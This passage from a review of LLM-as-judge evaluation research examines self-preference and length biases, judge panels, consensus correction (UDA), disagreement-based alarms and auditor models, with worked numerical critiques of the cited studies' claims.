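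CoEval also has the clearest example of biases cancelling. GPT-3.5 tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.177), while the small model SmolLM2 gave them higher ones (+0.234). The four-judge panel's average score barely correlated with length (+0.010). This depended on mixing stronger judges, which penalised length, with weaker ones, which rewarded it. The biases might not have cancelled in a panel of only strong judges.

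The system can counter family preference by leaving out any judge from the candidate's own family. Doing so changed no ranking and moved no score by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. But different candidates then face different panels. If the OpenAI judge is unusually strict, excluding it gives OpenAI's candidates an advantage. Evaluators who use this method need to adjust for each judge's general leniency first.

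*PeerRank* (2026) also has models score one another's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores that models gave themselves. A company that sells multi-model products co-wrote the paper, so it has an interest in the result.

The gap between 0.904 and 0.54 may not be entirely due to self-preference. When every model marks only itself, each one has a different marker, and a strict model will rank below a lenient one even if neither favors its own answers. When models mark one another, each candidate's score averages over many of the same markers, which removes most of the effect of differences in strictness.

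Correlations like these can also be high when the scores themselves are badly wrong. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80%, and their peers mark all of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones as correct. The peer scores will be 76%, 84% and 92%. Their correlation with the true accuracies is 1, but the weakest model's score is nearly double what it should be. These scores would correctly identify the best of the three models, but someone who needed a model that was right at least 75% of the time would accept all three when only the strongest qualifies.

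The accuracy estimates in CoEval's three-model test were within about two points of the true values. PeerRank's correlation of 0.904 supports its ranking but can't show that its scores were accurate.

### Moving judges toward a consensus

Instead of combining the judges, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, tried to correct each one so that it would agree better with the rest. They started from the usual rule for updating a candidate's Elo rating after each comparison:

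new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one comparison can change a rating. With *K* = 32 and two equally rated candidates, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

UDA uses a small neural network to choose *K* for each comparison and to replace the win or loss with a fraction. If the network set *K* to 10 and the result to 0.7, the same winner would gain only 2 points. The network takes numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the question, so it can learn to discount wins by answers that resemble the judge's. The researchers trained it to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of the ordinary ratings from all ten judges. Their algorithm doesn't list the judge's verdict among the network's inputs, so it is unclear how much of the judge's own opinion remains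 in the adjusted ratings.

The UDA paper trained the network on Arena-Hard questions and tested it on 100 new questions with human labels. With the correction, the typical spread between judges' ratings of the same model fell from 194 points to 71, and the judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Before correction, judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. Nobody tested UDA against an answer key.

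The plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. Averaging is therefore the better choice for anyone who already has all ten judges' verdicts. UDA makes more sense for someone who can run only one judge on new questions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus is the wrong target if most judges share a bias. They offer a proof that moving every judge toward the average never increases the total size of the judges' errors, though it may not reduce it. The table shows what happens to three judges' errors in rating one model when each judge moves halfway to the group's average.

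| Errors before (rating points) | Errors after | Total size of errors |
|---|---|---|
| +100, 0, −100 | +50, 0, −50 | 200 → 100 |
| +100, +80, +60 | +90, +80, +70 | 240 → 240 |
| +90, +90, 0 | +75, +75, +30 | 180 → 180 |

In the first row, the judges err in opposite directions, and the method halves their errors. In the second, all three judges overrate the model, perhaps because of its prose, and the method brings their scores closer together without making them more accurate. In the third, the method makes the only accurate judge less accurate.

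One of the researchers' experiments shows that judges can agree more while their ratings get worse. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, with a spread of 66 points. But their average correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.510, below the 0.651 measured before any correction.

### What disagreement can prove

Judges' verdicts can reveal something about their accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, begins with the simplest case, in which two judges give different verdicts on the same question. If only one can be right, at least one judge is wrong.

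He illustrates the idea with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. The graders were GPT-4 and the majority view of the benchmark's authors. Each could choose answer A, answer B or a tie, and they disagreed nine times. Together they must have made at least nine mistakes, so at least one of them made five or more and was right at most 80% of the time. If a user required 90% accuracy from both, these verdicts alone would prove that at least one had fallen short.

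The same verdicts can't show which grader judged poorly. They also can't rule out a problem with the question, such as two answers so close that "A" and "tie" are both reasonable.

Corrada-Emmanuel turns this into an alarm for more detailed standards. A user might require each judge to be right on more than half of the cases where A is better, more than half where B is better and more than half of the ties. A program goes through every possible combination of numbers of As, Bs and ties in the unknown answer key and checks whether the judges could have met the standard. The alarm goes off only if they couldn't have met it under any combination, so it never goes off for a panel that met the standard.

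He reports that the 25 comparisons triggered the alarm at this 50% standard. His published counts don't support that, because both graders would pass under the following answer key.

| GPT-4's verdict | Authors' verdict | Comparisons | Possible right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | B |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | A | 1 | Tie |
| Tie | B | 6 | B |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

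With this key, GPT-4 is right on all 3 As, 10 of the 18 Bs and all 4 ties. The authors are right on all 3 As, all 18 Bs and 3 of the 4 ties. Both exceed 50% in every category, so the alarm should not have gone off. The mistake is in the demonstration rather than the principle, but it leaves the paper without a working example of the full alarm.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are accurate. Two judges that agree on all 25 comparisons could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them. The absence of an alarm is therefore no evidence that the judges are accurate, especially if they were trained in similar ways. An alarm can give a user reason to stop trusting a panel, but it doesn't reduce a bias or estimate the judges' true accuracy.

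### Corrections to a single judge

Researchers have also tried to improve individual judges, for example by having them reason before grading, adjusting their win rates for formatting, giving them notes on a text's style (as in SciStyleBench), or calibrating their scores on a labelled sample. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* instead changed the question, replacing a single overall verdict with separate comparisons on several dimensions of quality, which requires only a new prompt. The narrower questions are meant to focus the judge on specific qualities, leaving less room for its general preference for an answer.

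The study measures bias using pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Its score is how often a judge picks its own answer, minus a baseline calculated from comparisons that don't include the judge's answers. Comparing the answers dimension by dimension reduced the score by 31.5% on average. At that rate, a judge that had favoured itself by 10 percentage points would still favour itself by about 7.

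GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored every answer out of 10, and a pair of answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. But the two models' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54, so some "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the models' classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. These were deliberately close cases, so the labels are reasonable but noisy.

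The 31.5% is evidence of a lower bias score but not of more accurate verdicts, since a judge that picked answers at random would score zero. Showing that accuracy had improved would require comparing the verdicts with known answers.

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) added a second model instead of changing the prompt. This model, the *auditor*, reads the judge's reasoning and verdict and then gives the final verdict. They expected an auditor from another model family to be less likely to accept the judge's mistakes.

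The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and the main test used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each prompt contained a misleading cue, such as an irrelevant remark, the user's own opinion, or a claim that experts or most people preferred a wrong option. These cues don't test self-preference or fluency bias, so the results are only indirectly relevant to either.

Across the four kinds of cue, Qwen alone was right 80.5% of the time. Adding GPT-4o as a permanent auditor raised this to 82.4%, and choosing a different auditor for each kind of cue raised it to 88.4%. The latter is a gain in true accuracy, but the researchers had to know in advance which cue each prompt contained, and they needed labelled questions to choose the auditors.

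A model that resisted the cues well on its own could still be a poor auditor. Kimi K2.5 alone was right on 87.5% of the questions that cited majority opinion and 82.0% of those that cited experts. As Qwen's auditor, it was right on only 40.0% and 50.0%. Reading Qwen's reasoning seems to have misled it, much as seeing a wrong total misled GPT-4 on Benjamin's books.

By the published figures, Kimi alone averaged 88.6% over the four kinds of cue, as good as the whole auditing system. The two numbers come from slightly different sets of questions, but someone free to replace the judge would probably gain little from auditing it. Wang and colleagues had in mind users who must keep a particular judge, for reasons such as cost or limits on where their data may go.

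They also conclude that an auditor from the judge's own family isn't enough, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family. The same-family test paired a small Qwen judge with a large Qwen auditor, while the other tests used the large Qwen judge, so the judge's ability differed as well as the auditor's family.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of résumés. Telling it to focus on the content reduced its measured bias from 82% to 61%, and using a panel reduced it to 30%. We would expect the panel to have the larger effect if the other judges didn't share GPT-4o's bias toward its own text.

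But nobody in a résumé test knows which applicant would do the job better, so a lower bias score can't show that the judge chose better applicants. The judge could have stopped favouring its own prose and started favouring something else equally irrelevant to the job. To find out whether its choices improved, researchers would need a record of how the applicants later performed, or at least the independent judgement of experienced recruiters who didn't know which résumés a model had written.
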